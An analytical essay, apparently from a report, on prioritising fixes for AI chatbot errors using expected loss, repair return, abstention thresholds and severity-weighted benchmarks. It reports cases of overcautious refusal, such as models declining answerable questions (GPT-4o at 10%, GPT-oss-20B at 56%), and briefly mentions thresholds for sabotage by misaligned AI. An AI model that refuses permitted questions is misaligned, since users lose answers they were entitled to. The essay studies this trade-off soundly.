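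Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and AI that automates research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. Google has "red lines" for weapons and misalignment, and in September 2026 it added lower levels that it tracks as a model approaches those lines (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Microsoft's February 2025 framework tracked weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and rated models from low to critical risk.

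Such concerns can stop a release. Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public in September 2026, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

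None of these thresholds is designed for ordinary factual errors. Anthropic says its policy focuses on catastrophic risks and that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. OpenAI's limit of 50 deaths applies to a single incident. If a chatbot recommended fatal doses to 60 people in separate conversations over a year, each death might count as its own incident, and none would reach the limit. OpenAI has a broader plan for responding to safety incidents, which includes rating their severity, but its framework doesn't include the scale.

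The developer of a health chatbot could still apply the idea by refusing to release a version that recommends lethal doses. To enforce this, the developer would have to decide how many test questions to ask and how many lethal answers to tolerate, so it would need a probability after all. Once the chatbot had passed, the threshold also wouldn't help the developer choose whether to fix misconception echoing or recall errors first.

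The AI companies also consider probability. OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for most of its categories. Anthropic's case that its models are safe enough includes the claim that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Both companies use severity to choose which risks to study and then ask how likely those risks are.

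## The case for estimating expected loss

A developer can compare rare, serious errors with common, slight ones by estimating how much harm each kind does in total. The formula for one kind of error is:

expected loss = number of answers × error rate × share uncaught × average cost of an uncaught error

In the public health chat, as calculated earlier, the expected loss per 10,000 answers is 2,000 units from fabrication (40 errors, half of them uncaught, at an average of 100 units per uncaught error), 1,080 from misconception echoing and 360 from recall errors. In the staff document assistant, it is 4,800 units from search errors, 270 from misconception echoing and 100 from fabrication.

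Within one deployment, the number of answers is the same for every kind of error, so it doesn't affect the order in which to fix them. It does matter to a developer who looks after two products. Per 10,000 answers, the staff assistant causes more harm than the chat (5,170 units compared with 3,440). But if the chat answers ten times as many questions, it causes over six times as much harm a week.

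The average harm is easy to get wrong because a few very bad outcomes can make up most of it. If 999 of every 1,000 uncaught fabrications did 10 units of harm and the other one did 90,000, the average would be about 100. A team that looked at a handful of typical cases would estimate the average at 10, and fabrication would drop from first place in the chat to last.

### Cost-based FMEA and decision theory

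Engineers first used this formula for manufactured goods. *Economic Impact Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Brennan, 2017) credits it to Gilchrist, who in 1993 proposed multiplying the cost of a failure by the number of products, the probability that one fails and the probability that the faulty product reaches a customer. *Scenario-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis Using Expected Cost*, by Kmenta and Ishii, also proposes replacing the RPN with probability and cost. A team using their method writes out each chain of events from cause to final effect, multiplies its probability by its cost, and adds up the results.

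Measuring the share of errors that go uncaught also clears up an ambiguity in what FMEA means by "detection". The *Life Cost Based FMEA Manual* notes that the term can mean the maker catching a fault before sale or the customer noticing it before it causes a disaster. A language model's answer may likewise pass through a software check and then a reader, and calculating expected loss requires the share of errors that get past both.

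The formula applies decision theory's rule of choosing the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some scale of value. The scale doesn't have to measure money or rise in proportion to the number of people harmed. Someone who thinks 100 deaths in one incident are more than 100 times as bad as one death can assign that incident a loss more than 100 times as large.

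Spencer and Rhee (2004), in *Comparison Study of Electromagnet and Permanent Magnet Systems for an Accelerator*, show what the method can do with good data. They used five years of failure records from an existing particle accelerator to estimate losses at a proposed one. In the worst case, failures of its 4,168 large power supplies would cost $947.7 million over 30 years, mostly because physicists would lose time with the beam. Adding a backup for each supply would reduce that loss to $29.3 million, and the backups would cost several tens of millions to build.

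These figures assume that an hour of lost beam time costs $50,000, which Spencer and Rhee admit is debatable. At $10,000 an hour, the lowest value they tried, the saving would still be about $180 million, so the backups are worth buying at either value. Spencer and Rhee complain that teams using traditional FMEA don't check whether a design change costs less than the failures it prevents.

### Loss removed per week of work

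The largest loss isn't always the best one to work on first, because some errors are much harder to fix than others. A better guide is the return on repair effort:

return = (loss removed − loss from new errors) ÷ weeks of work

The next table applies this to three fictional repairs, assuming for now that they cause no new errors.

| Repair to the public health chat | Loss per 10,000 answers | Share removed | Loss removed | Weeks of work | Return per week |
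|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabrication | 2,000 | 30% | 600 | 6 | 100 |
| Misconception echoing | 1,080 | 50% | 540 | 4 | 135 |
| Recall error | 360 | 60% | 216 | 1 | 216 |

The order is now the reverse of the order by expected loss. Recall errors do the least harm, but the team can remove most of that harm in a week.

Making the repairs with the highest return first prevents the most harm while the work is under way. Suppose the chat gives 10,000 answers a week and the team will make all three repairs, which takes 11 weeks. If the team fixes recall errors first, then misconception echoing, then fabrication, it will have prevented 5,400 units of harm by the end. In the opposite order, it will have prevented 3,540.

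A deadline can change the best choice. If the team has only ten weeks, it can't make all three repairs. Fixing fabrication and misconception echoing removes 1,140 units per 10,000 answers, more than any other pair, so the team should leave out recall errors even though fixing them has the highest return. With so few repairs, the team can easily compare every combination that fits the deadline.

Earlier cost-based methods ranked failures by expected loss alone. Brennan's main contribution was to include the cost of the repair, which is subtracted from the saving. Unlike the saving per week of staff time, this difference shows whether a repair is worth making at all, but a team can calculate it only if it can express both harm and staff time in money.

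### Using ranges to test the top choice

All the figures in the table are single guesses, and a team can test each one by working out how wrong it would have to be to change the order of the repairs. The recall repair would no longer rank above the misconception repair if it took 1.7 weeks instead of one, if it removed 37% of the loss instead of 60%, or if an uncaught recall error did 1.8 units of harm instead of 3.

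When several guesses are uncertain, the team can give each one a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from every range, works out the ranking and repeats this thousands of times. Spencer and Rhee ran their simulation 5,000 times.

Suppose the recall repair could take anywhere from one to three weeks and the misconception repair from three to six, with every length equally likely and everything else as in the table. The misconception repair then comes first 53% of the time, the recall repair 39% and the fabrication repair 8%. The recall repair is no longer the most likely to come first because its original estimate of one week was the shortest in its range.

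The ranges also show what to find out next. If a short trial shows that the recall repair will take no more than 1.2 weeks, that repair comes first, however long the misconception repair takes. If it will take more than about 2.2 weeks, it can't come first.

The top choice in the staff assistant is much less likely to change. Removing only 10% of the loss from search errors would save 480 units, while eliminating both misconception echoing and fabrication would save 370. The search repair would drop from first place only if it were very slow or very ineffective.

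### Repairs that cause new errors

One way to reduce fabrication is to train a model to decline to answer when it is uncertain. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that rarely declined to answer. The training rewarded correct answers and admissions of uncertainty, and gave no reward for wrong answers. Afterwards, the model declined 55.2% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, so it would have got most of the declined questions wrong.

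Other tests show that declining to answer can prevent false answers but also make a model less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described the subject of a question correctly 38.8% of the time. Llama declined more often and gave a false description 30% of the time, compared with 59% for Gemma. But GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 56% of the questions, which would make it useless for many purposes. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested older OpenAI models on 50 questions. Instructions to abstain stopped GPT-4o from answering without evidence, but it also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

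People who count only wrong answers can easily miss the loss from unnecessary refusals. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial document assistants, including one made by its authors' own company, CustomGPT.ai. In pilot runs, a third of the CustomGPT.ai assistant's failures were refusals to answer even though the search had found the answer.

Suppose a correct answer from the public health chat is worth 2 units more than a refusal. The fabrication repair removes 600 units of loss, but it also makes the chat decline 200 questions that it would have answered correctly. Those refusals add 400 units of loss, so the net reduction is 200 units and the return falls from 100 units a week to 33. With 300 needless refusals, the repair would have no net benefit. If the chat needlessly declined 10% of the questions it now answers correctly, as GPT-4o did in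 the small test, the repair would add over three times as much loss as it removes.

### When a model should decline to answer

The right number of refusals depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect this score if it answers:

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Answering pays only if this is more than 0, which means

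*p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is 0 and guessing is always the better choice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models guess so much. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews gave no credit for "I don't know", so developers who train models to do well on them are rewarding guesses.

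Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold *t* in each question and setting the penalty to *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (They print a penalty of 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3.) If the threshold weren't stated, a cautious model and a bold one could each be best under a different penalty, with no way to tell which penalty applied.

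They write that the penalty would ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer does in practice, but that this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They also admit that their method treats all wrong answers as equally bad.

A developer who has estimated expected losses for one deployment can set a better penalty for wrong answers. The penalty is the average harm from a wrong answer, including those people catch, divided by how much more a correct answer is worth than a refusal. In the public health chat, a correct answer is worth 2 units more than a refusal, and an average fabrication does 0.5 × 100 = 50 units of harm.

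| Error the chat might make | Average harm per error | Penalty *k* | Answer only if more likely to be right than |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabrication | 50 | 25 | 96% |
| Misconception echoing | 9 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Recall error | 1.2 | 0.6 | 38% |

The chat model should therefore be very reluctant to cite a medical study it isn't sure about, but usually try to answer a question about a date. Training it to decline whenever it is less than 96% sure would prevent many recall errors, but it would also prevent a much larger number of useful answers. The thresholds work only if the developer can tell how likely an answer is to be right and what kind of error it would be if it is wrong.

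### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Some recent benchmarks take points off for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a correct one raises it, so answering raises a model's expected score when the model is more than 50% sure.

When the benchmark came out in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the revised version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with 67. The improvement is probably larger than these scores suggest, because the revision removed questions that had become too easy.

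Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its score implies that it gets about 12% wrong. It therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. The figure for Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model on this measure, is 4%.

A heavier penalty for wrong answers could change which model is best. A hypothetical cautious model might answer 60% of the questions correctly and get 4% of the rest wrong, or 1.6% of the total. It would score 58 with a penalty of 1 and lose to Claude Fable 5.2, but with a penalty of 9 it would win by 46 to −29.

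In Do Rosario and colleagues' test of document assistants, penalising wrong answers changed which assistant came first. Google's assistant had the highest accuracy, at 96.8%, and declined only 0.2% of the questions. OpenAI's had an accuracy of 94.8% and declined 3.3%, but it came first with a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer. The test included 18 questions whose answers weren't in the documents, and the researchers penalised any answer to these, even a correct one. OpenAI's assistant would still have come first without this rule.

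The company's own product came last on both measures, so the study can't have been designed only to flatter it. OpenAI's assistant led at every penalty from 1 to 9, so the choice of penalty within that range didn't affect which assistant came first. A developer who is unsure how bad a wrong answer is can also vary the penalty and see whether the result changes.

### Comparing unlike harms

The most common complaint about expected loss is that it puts very different harms on one scale. A wrong date wastes a reader's time, an invented study may mislead a doctor, and a folk remedy may delay treatment. There is no obvious way to weigh these harms against each other, and some people find the attempt offensive.

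The usual reply is that any ranking implies an exchange rate between minor and severe failures. Ranking by count treats every failure as equally bad, a risk priority number (RPN) takes the rate from its severity ratings, and sorting strictly by severity means that no number of minor failures can outweigh one severe failure.

The team also doesn't need to know the exact cost of either error, only whether the ratio between them is above or below a threshold. In the public health chat, the recall repair takes a week of work and prevents 72 uncaught errors. The fabrication repair takes six weeks and prevents six, or one per week of work. Fixing fabrication first therefore makes sense only if an uncaught fabrication is at least 72 times as bad as an uncaught recall error. The invented costs give a ratio of 33, so the recall repair should come first. Published error weights offer some guidance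 on ratios like this.

I think this reply succeeds against people who prefer a count or an RPN, since they are using weights already and haven't examined them.

This argument for estimating expected loss is weaker against someone who believes that no number of wrong dates could outweigh a death, because that person has deliberately given death that weight. A developer can respect this view by setting a firm limit on lethal errors and using expected loss for everything else. Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks.

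### Rare events and other people's losses

Expected loss is least useful when nobody knows the error rate. In the earlier example of a chatbot that might invent a fatal dose, the expected harm was anywhere from 100 to 100,000 units per 10,000 answers. A four-week repair that halved it would prevent between 12.5 and 12,500 units for each week of work, so it could be the worst repair on the list or by far the best. The sensible next step is to narrow the range by asking the model thousands of questions about doses. If the team can't do that in time, it has to fall back on severity.

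A team also has to decide whose losses to count. Brennan's list of costs from failures that reach customers includes warranty claims, recalls, complaints, discounts, penalties and lawsuits, which are all costs to the company. A patient who follows bad advice from a chatbot and never complains would add nothing to the total. In the New Mexico case, the court fined the lawyer, so a developer that counted only its own costs could have put the loss at zero.

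Touzet and colleagues argue that AI risk models should include harm to society as well as to the developer. For a health chatbot, this could change which failures to fix first, because people are more likely to complain about an obvious error than about a misconception they still believe. A company can calculate expected loss with and without harm to society, but it should say which total it used to set its priorities.

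### What risk modellers can estimate now

Researchers have recently begun to estimate expected losses from advanced AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) developed a method for estimating losses from cyberattacks that use AI. They multiply the number of attackers by the number of attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. They first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.

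There is little historical data, so the experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They discuss their answers, revise them and feed them into a Monte Carlo simulation. The results show which uncertain number most affects the total, and therefore where more research would help most.

As a check, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a security expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert, and spotting a planted mistake is easier than knowing the right number. A single risk model can also take experts up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risks where a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling those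 separately.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that AI risk modeling has no agreed best method. It notes that traditional risk models work well in nuclear power and aerospace because engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI can fail in too many ways for engineers to make such a list.

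The developer of a health chatbot has an easier job. The developer can count answers from server logs, measure catch rates and the rates of common errors with tests, and roughly estimate repair time from past projects. For the loss from an uncaught error, the developer will usually need a low guess, a high guess and a best guess, as Murray and colleagues asked of their experts.

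## Whether weighting by severity changes the order

A developer's guesses about harm matter only if they change what the developer fixes first. If one kind of error is both more common and more harmful than another, it comes first however heavily harm is weighted. Severity can change the order only when the less common error is more harmful and harm is weighted heavily enough to offset the difference in frequency.

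Most of the evidence compares models rather than kinds of error, so a study can show that weighting errors by severity changes which model looks safest without showing which of that model's errors to fix first.

### How severity-weighted scores work

Translation researchers weight errors by severity in a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator marks each error, puts it in a category such as mistranslation or punctuation, and grades its severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues gave a minor error 1 penalty point and a major error 5. But they gave a minor punctuation error only 0.1 points, and a passage so garbled that it no longer translated the original 25.

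The choice of weights can change which system ranks higher. Here are the error counts for two fictional translation systems in their translations of the same document.

| System | Minor errors | Major errors | Penalty if a major error counts as 1 | Penalty if it counts as 3 | Penalty if it counts as 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 12 | 1 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 19 |

System A makes 1 major error and 12 minor ones, and System B makes 3 major errors and 4 minor ones. The break-even weight is the difference in minor errors divided by the difference in major errors, or (12 − 4) ÷ (3 − 1) = 4, so the systems tie if a major error is as bad as four minor ones. System B is better at a lower weight, such as three, and System A is better at a higher one, such as five.

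Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking stable with telling systems apart. They didn't base the weight on measured harm. Their ranking of systems from a 2020 translation competition differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking. But they also used professional translators instead of crowd workers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

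The current MQM standard uses weights of 0, 1, 5 and 25 for neutral, minor, major and critical errors. Since 2024, the annual WMT translation competition has relied mostly on a cheaper method, in which raters mark minor and major errors and then give the passage an overall score from 0 to 100. Each rater decides how much the errors matter, which avoids arguments over fixed weights but leaves readers unable to inspect the weighting.

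OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) sets weights case by case. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 doctors helped write the criteria for judging a model's reply to each one. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

Suppose a perfect reply earns 20 points. One reply earns 14 points for useful advice but loses 8 for a dangerous instruction, so it scores 30%. A shorter reply earns 8 points, makes no errors and scores 40%. If the doctors had set the penalty for the dangerous instruction at 4 points, the first reply would have scored 50% and ranked above the shorter one.

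Setting points separately for each case makes it possible to deduct more for the same mistake where it would do more harm. But enough points for good advice can offset the deduction for a dangerous instruction. CareGuardAI prevents this by scoring safety separately.

### An audit of orthodontic advice

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models the same 100 questions about orthodontics. The models, all now superseded, had no access to search. Allaf and Ozcan sorted the errors into three tiers according to what a clinician who believed the answer might do:

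- Clinical errors could change a patient's treatment. One example is detailed instructions for a treatment protocol that doesn't exist.
- Operational errors could waste time or money, such as a description of a bracket system that nobody makes.
- Epistemic errors make an answer hard to check. Most were references that the researchers couldn't trace.

Of the 500 answers, 449 contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 contained a clinical error. Operational errors appeared in 98 answers and epistemic errors in 420. These counts overlap because an answer could fall into more than one tier.

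A developer who went by count would fix the references first. Clinical errors would come first only if an answer with one were more than about 6.5 times as bad as an answer with an epistemic error (420 ÷ 65). Giving clinical errors MQM's weight of 5 for major errors would keep references first, but giving them its weight of 25 for critical errors would move clinical errors to first place.

A single severity rating for fabrication would hide the difference in severity between invented protocols and invented references, so a team building an orthodontic assistant should list them separately. A team building a legal assistant might rate invented references higher, because courts punish lawyers for citing them.

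The ranking of the five models changed much less.

| Model | Answers with any hallucination | Answers with a clinical error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% |

Allaf and Ozcan write that the two measures rank the models differently, but only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o swap places, and they are within two points of each other on both. The spread changes more, shrinking from 27 points to 6. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Allaf and Ozcan couldn't distinguish any two models by their clinical errors.

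The models may still differ in safety, because with 100 questions the study had only a 56% chance of detecting a gap of 6 points. Rare errors also leave less room for a large gap in percentage points. Llama gave about 1.4 times as many answers with a hallucination as Claude, but 1.6 times as many with a clinical error, so the relative difference was larger for clinical errors.

The overall hallucination rate mostly reflects how models handle references. Llama gave 10.8 references per answer, and searches found no record of 49% of them. Claude gave 3.0 per answer, and searches found no record of 16%. Of the 449 answers counted as hallucinations, 78 were included only because a failed database request left a reference unchecked. Excluding them leaves 371.

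### How the audit's design affects its results

Allaf and Ozcan devised the tiers after their main analysis and call them exploratory. No outside clinician rated the answers. They tested six definitions of a clinical error, and the share of answers with one ranged from 11% to 44%. When they counted invented devices as clinical errors, the share was 25% and the models differed clearly. Counting invented devices is reasonable, because a dentist who plans treatment around a bracket that doesn't exist has made a clinical mistake.

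The questions also affect the result. Forty-five of the 100 questions contained something false, such as a made-up bracket system listed among real ones. Of the 225 answers to these questions, 60 (27%) contained a clinical error, compared with 5 of the 275 answers (2%) to the other questions.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring rules. An answer could count as describing an invented protocol only if the question contained an invented element, so a protocol made up in reply to an ordinary question would not have counted. The rules also excluded any answer that expressed doubt, although dropping this exclusion raised the overall rate only from 13.0% to 14.4%.

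Real users probably ask fewer questions with false premises than the audit included. If 5% of questions had one and the two error rates stayed the same, about 3% of answers would contain a clinical error. The audit therefore gives a poor estimate of how often such errors happen in practice.

The invented protocols are fabrications, but the models were elaborating on a false statement from the user, which is also how some misconception echoing starts. Training a model to question false premises might reduce both kinds of failure. Connecting it to a search engine might help less, because a model can find real documents and still fail to reject the premise.

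### Fabrications and recall errors in ERRORQUAKE

Wang compared kinds of error more directly. Each of 21 open models answered 10,000 questions, and other models graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 in half-point steps. Three people also graded a sample of 519 answers and sorted the errors into six categories. The next table shows how common recall errors and fabrications were in that sample.

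| Severity of error | Recall errors | Fabrications |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slight (0.5–1.0) | 71% | 0% |
| Severe (2.0–4.0) | 14% | 39% |
| All errors | 36% | 22% |

Recall errors are more common than fabrications overall, but fabrications outnumber them almost three to one among severe errors. If this held for a developer's own system, it would be a good reason to fix fabrications first.

The severity scale already ranks fabrication as severe. Its instructions define 3.5 as a minor fabrication and 4.0 as a major one, such as an invented statute or court case. A wrong middle name gets a 1.0 and a wrong country of origin a 2.0. A rater who follows these instructions can't call an invented book a slight error, even if it does no harm. The absence of slight fabrications is therefore a result of how the scale is defined, not evidence about language models.

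The definitions don't fully explain the 39%, because the severe group starts at 2.0. But Wang chose the sample to include answers from every level of severity, so the percentages don't show what users would encounter. In a better test, raters would judge how much harm an answer could do, using a scale that doesn't mention fabrication, and other people would classify the errors.

The study has no separate category for misconception echoing, so a developer couldn't use its results to decide whether to fix that failure before or after fabrication.

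### ERRORQUAKE's ranking of models

The main claim of Wang's study is that models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are. It borrows a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ *N*(*m*) = *a* − *bm*

Here *N*(*m*) is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*, and *a* sets the overall number. The slope *b* shows how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. With each extra point of severity, errors become ten times rarer if *b* is 1, but only about three times rarer if *b* is 0.5. A lower *b* should therefore mean that a larger share of a model's errors are severe.

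By this measure, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different slopes. The leading example is DeepSeek-V3.2 (slope 0.655) and Ministral-14B (slope 1.122), which both made errors in about 59% of their answers. The study's own counts contradict these slopes, which imply that DeepSeek-V3.2 makes more severe errors.

| Severity of at least | DeepSeek-V3.2, errors per million answers | Ministral-14B, errors per million answers |
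|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.0 | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 makes fewer errors than Ministral-14B at every threshold except 3.0, where the two are almost level. In about 4,000 answers per model, each made 17 errors at 3.0, while at 3.5 DeepSeek-V3.2 made two and Ministral-14B made three. A developer would have no reason to prefer Ministral-14B based on severity.

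The slopes are also unreliable. In the full table of results, they are 0.595 and 0.991 instead of 0.655 and 1.122. That table fits DeepSeek's slope to all its errors but Ministral's only to errors of 2.5 or more, so the two slopes cover different parts of the scale. Another table fits Ministral's slope to all its errors and gives 0.534, which is lower than either value for DeepSeek.

The ranking also depends on having all nine levels of the severity scale. When Wang combined them into five, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original. But in a pilot study, a human rater could reliably distinguish only six levels, so few teams could measure severity finely enough to use *b*.

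Simply counting the severe errors gives a more convincing example of a changed order. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, made errors in 56% of its answers, compared with 61% for the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B, but it made far more severe errors. 371 of its answers scored 3.0 or more, while only 106 of the larger model's scored even 2.5 or more. Some of the difference may come from the grading, because the second of the two grading models often failed to score small models' answers.

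Wang also tried to use each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. A team that wants to know how often severe errors happen will have to look for them directly.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Some of the best evidence on severity concerns a failure other than false statements. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 notes on medical consultations, nearly all written by GPT-4, against the transcripts, with two doctors checking each note. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or care.

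| Type of error | Total | Major | Share that were major |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucination | 191 | 84 | 44% |
| Omission | 1,712 | 286 | 17% |

Omissions outnumbered hallucinations among both major and minor errors, with 1,426 minor omissions to 107 minor hallucinations, so omissions come first however much more a major error counts than a minor one. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to harm patients. This is right for a single error, because a hallucination was over two and a half times as likely as an omission to be major.

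If we ignore minor errors, the order could still change if a major hallucination were at least 3.4 times as bad as a major omission (286 ÷ 84). That is possible, since an invented instruction to stop a drug may do more harm than a missing detail of family history. But the major and minor grades are too broad to show whether the difference is that large.

The ranking of two prompts that Asgari and colleagues tested depends on how much worse a hallucination is than an omission. Over 25 notes, one prompt produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. The second is better unless a hallucination is more than ten times as bad as an omission. With so few hallucinations, chance could explain the difference between 1 and 2. An earlier prompt had produced 4 major hallucinations and 24 major omissions, so both later prompts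 were better under any weighting.

The study used staged consultations and an old model, and all its authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes software for writing clinical notes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports similar feedback from doctors who used AI summaries of real patient records. When a summary was inaccurate, they reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. Only ten doctors took part, though, and one of the hallucinations they found was serious. The summary described a patient's moderate heart valve narrowing as severe, which could have led to the wrong treatment.

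Evidence on the severity of failures is scarce. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 studies, only one of which analysed risks to patients. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that individual errors by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a low potential for harm on average, but a low average can still include a few dangerous errors.

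### Severe errors in medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) built a larger test from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. It has 100 cases and ten variations on each. For every case, three physicians rated a list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action and an error of omission if it leaves out a needed one.

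In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a dangerous reaction to an infusion and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra drugs to reduce the risk.

The test gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Across 20 general models and four specialised medical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

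Omissions were also the largest category in ErrorAtlas, which counted errors without weighting them. In both rankings, a team that listed only fabrications, misconceptions and retrieval errors would have missed the top-ranked failure.

The 80% figure is probably too high for most uses. Wu and colleagues found that their automated grader was very strict and often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. The figure is most appropriate for readers who treat the answer as complete.

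### What the published weights imply for the invented example

A developer can take severity weights from MQM and NOHARM. The table below applies them to the public health chat, with fabrications given the more serious grade and the other errors counted as minor.

| Kind of error | Uncaught per 10,000 answers | Fabrication counts as 1 | Fabrication counts as 5 | Fabrication counts as 8 | Fabrication counts as 25 |
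|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabrication | 20 | 20 | 100 | 160 | 500 |
| Misconception echoing | 108 | 108 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| Recall error | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Fabrication moves from last to first when each fabrication is weighted more than six times as heavily as a recall error. MQM's weight of 5 for a major error is just below that threshold, and NOHARM's weight of 8 for a moderate error is above it. Under the invented costs, an uncaught fabrication is 33 times as bad as a recall error and 10 times as bad as a misconception, so fabrication would come first even if the developer had overestimated its cost by a third.

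In the staff document assistant, one fabrication and 240 search errors go uncaught per 10,000 answers. A fabrication would have to be more than 240 times as bad as a search error for fabrication to come first, and all the published weights are far below that. The developer can therefore fix search errors first without deciding how bad a fabrication is.

The published weights shouldn't decide a close case like the chat. Wu and colleagues chose theirs much as Freitag and colleagues did, by looking for a stable ranking. They tried many combinations and took the lowest weights at which a small change barely affected the order of the models. That is sensible for a benchmark, which needs a stable ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one.

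### Major errors in system cards

AI companies sometimes report severe errors separately. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, gives the share of factual claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one major factual error. OpenAI used prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations and had a model with web access check the answers.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error |
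|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The two versions of GPT-5 come first on both measures, while o3 and GPT-4o, two older models, swap places. Severity may not be the reason for the swap, because one measure counts claims and the other counts answers. A model that makes more claims per answer has more chances to include a major error. Comparing the share of claims with a major error would be fairer.

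Counting only answers with a major error is also a way of weighting by severity. It gives minor errors a weight of zero and treats an answer with five major errors the same as an answer with one. The result is easy to understand, and nobody has to justify a specific weight like 5 or 24. But the result depends on which errors are classed as major, and the model that checked the answers agreed with human reviewers only 75% of the time even on whether a claim was correct.

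The card doesn't divide major errors by kind. A developer could use it to choose a model but would still have to read the wrong answers to find out whether they came from fabrications or recall errors.

### Whether people and models agree on severity

All these scores depend on someone grading severity consistently. People can do this fairly well when they share instructions and look at real answers, as the Geneva reviewers did. In Wang's study, agreement between individual human raters was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and reliability for the average of three ratings was 0.85. The models that graded the answers were less consistent, with 0.37 for a single grade and 0.55 for the average of two.

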